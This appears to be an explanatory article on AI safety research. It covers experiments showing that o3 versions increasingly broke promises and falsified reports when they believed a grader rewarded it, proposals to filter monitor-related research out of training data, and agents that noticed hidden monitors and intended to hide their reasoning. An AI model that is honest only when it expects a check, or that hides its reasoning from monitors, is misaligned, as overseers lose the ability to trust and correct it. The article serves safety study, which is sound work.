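Training documents can change what a model does, as well as what it writes in its reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used such documents to find out whether a model behaves well because its developer wants it to or because it expects a reward. These two motives normally produce the same behavior, since developers try to reward what they want, so the researchers had to make the model believe that its grader would reward the opposite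 of what its developer wanted.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may infer that it is being tested and do whatever it predicts the tester wants.

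Each copy then received a programming task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3 from the training run in which metagaming had become more common, before any safety training. The table shows how often each one broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
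|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. The gap was again small in the early version and large in the late version. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and it often stated the choice in its chain of thought.

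These documents mainly changed the true rate. The 9% means that the model kept its promise about nine times out of ten when it believed that honesty would earn a reward, which a developer could read as a success for announced monitoring. But a model that is honest because it expects a grader to check may stop being honest where it expects no check, or where it believes the grader prefers something else. Polluters in some American counties similarly cut their emissions on the days when the monitors ran.

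The difference between the two copies' rates of breaking the promise is more informative than either rate alone. Both sets of documents discussed honesty and promises at length, which may have made the models more honest. In the early version, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before it read the documents. But this effect should be similar in both copies, so subtracting one rate from the other mostly removes it.

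Højmark and colleagues also measured the gap with morally neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Four versions of o3, from early to late in training, increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more obedient to any authority they read about.

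To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but in three of four tests the version trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one question of style, its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

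The evidence that this tendency grows with training comes from a single training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If another developer found no gap, the model might be indifferent to the grader, or it might not have learned what the documents said. Future models might also detect that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

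### Proposals to filter the training data

If training on documents about monitors can make a model harder to monitor, developers could leave those documents out. Haskins and colleagues suggest trying this, or directly reducing how well a model can control its own reasoning.

An older and much broader version of this idea appears in an essay on an AI safety forum. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that to deceive its overseers, a model with bad goals would have to know that it is an AI in training, how training works, what its overseers look for and how they might inspect its internal computations. The essay therefore proposes removing documents from the training data if they explain how models like it work or describe methods for detecting and correcting misaligned models. The crudest version would drop the main AI safety forums and all the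 machine learning papers in the largest online archive, which by the essay's guess would remove about 80% of the relevant material.

One objection is that AI could hardly help with safety research, as many researchers hope it will, without having read any. The essay proposes testing the filtered model first and teaching it the research later if it seems safe, while still withholding the exact tests developers use to catch misbehavior. Another objection is that good training text is scarce, but the essay says safety forums are a tiny fraction of it. Removing all machine learning papers might make the model less capable, and the essay describes that loss as acceptable. One commenter thought removing whole websites was too crude and suggested having a language model search the data for narrow topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception.

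*Treat your obfuscated chains of thought like live bioweapons* makes a much narrower proposal. Researchers who train models against monitors produce many transcripts of reasoning that successfully hides something. The post recommends keeping these transcripts away from any software that might use them for training, because a model could learn from them how to obfuscate. This would take little effort, and researchers could still publish their results.

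Some people want to filter the data for a different reason. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025) worried that text about AIs turning against people could make models more likely to do so. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models trained on the ordinary mixture made misaligned choices 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, but adding many documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it to 9%. Later training shrank these differences but didn't remove them.

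That experiment measured whether models chose to misbehave, not whether they hid their reasoning. It supports the general idea that training documents about AI affect how a model behaves. It also suggests that adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones, though this may not hold for documents about monitors.

### Whether filtering could work

Developers have had some success filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data for some of Anthropic's models. This cut the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of such knowledge by a third and left their useful abilities intact. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of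 whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. In models with 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), filtering made learning the unwanted subject about 7,000 times less efficient.

Knowledge of monitoring is probably harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of how to build a weapon. Building a weapon requires many technical details, so a filter that removes most of them may be enough, but a model may start hiding its reasoning once it learns that somebody reads it. Suppose that 100,000 training documents mention reasoning monitors and a filter catches 99% of them. The model will still read 1,000. That may be too few to affect it, but the original 100,000 may also have been too few, because they were scattered among billions of other documents. Haskins and colleagues tested only concentrated exposure, so their results don't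 establish how many documents it takes.

A developer could test whether documents about a monitor help a model evade it by training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary data and one on data with those documents removed, and giving both a reason to misbehave. If the monitor caught the same share of misconduct in each, removing the documents would not be worth the effort.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from learning about its monitor later. Papers and system cards are public, and a model with a web browser can look them up. An agent may also infer that it is being monitored without reading about it. In *Noticing the Watcher*, agents whose work was repeatedly blocked by a hidden monitor became confident in up to 19% of episodes that someone was reading their reasoning. The few that then intended to hide their reasoning failed.

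Filtering could also make a model less useful. For example, a filtered model might be worse at recognizing obfuscation if it served as a reasoning monitor. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* discusses a similar concern, that a model may need to know about something harmful in order to refuse to help with it.

### The case for openness

*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers* argues against some people's conclusion that researchers should avoid discussing AI's dangers in public at all. The page, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the risk of human extinction from AI, says that a plan that depends on nobody online saying an AI is unsafe is "very obviously not a serious plan". It also argues that any AI clever enough to be dangerous could work out the important ideas on its own.

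This argument is strong against silence but weaker against filtering, because a developer can leave a paper out of the training data without asking anyone not to publish it. Filtering can't guarantee success, for the same reasons that silence can't, but it could still be worth doing if it takes little effort and delays the problem.

Unlike filtering, secrecy would also keep outsiders from checking companies' claims that their monitoring works and from improving on their work. Because Haskins and colleagues published their experiment, another team could rebuild their model and find a way to repair it. Redwood Research could question OpenAI's account of its grading accident because the company had written one, and METR, which tests AI models, has similarly reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Other researchers can also build on the tests that OpenAI published with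 *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Developers also have a practical reason to be honest with the models. The agents in *Noticing the Watcher* were told their reasoning was private. A developer who tells a model this while reading its reasoning is relying on the model never finding out. If the model does find out, it has less reason to believe the developer's other statements, including ones people need it to believe, such as that the person it is about to attack is real.

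A developer can leave documents out of the training data without lying to the model. It could filter out detailed accounts of what its monitors miss and still tell the model truthfully that someone may read its reasoning. A notice like this did little harm in Mehta's experiment, but it hasn't been tested on a model with as much to hide as the ones Haskins and colleagues trained.
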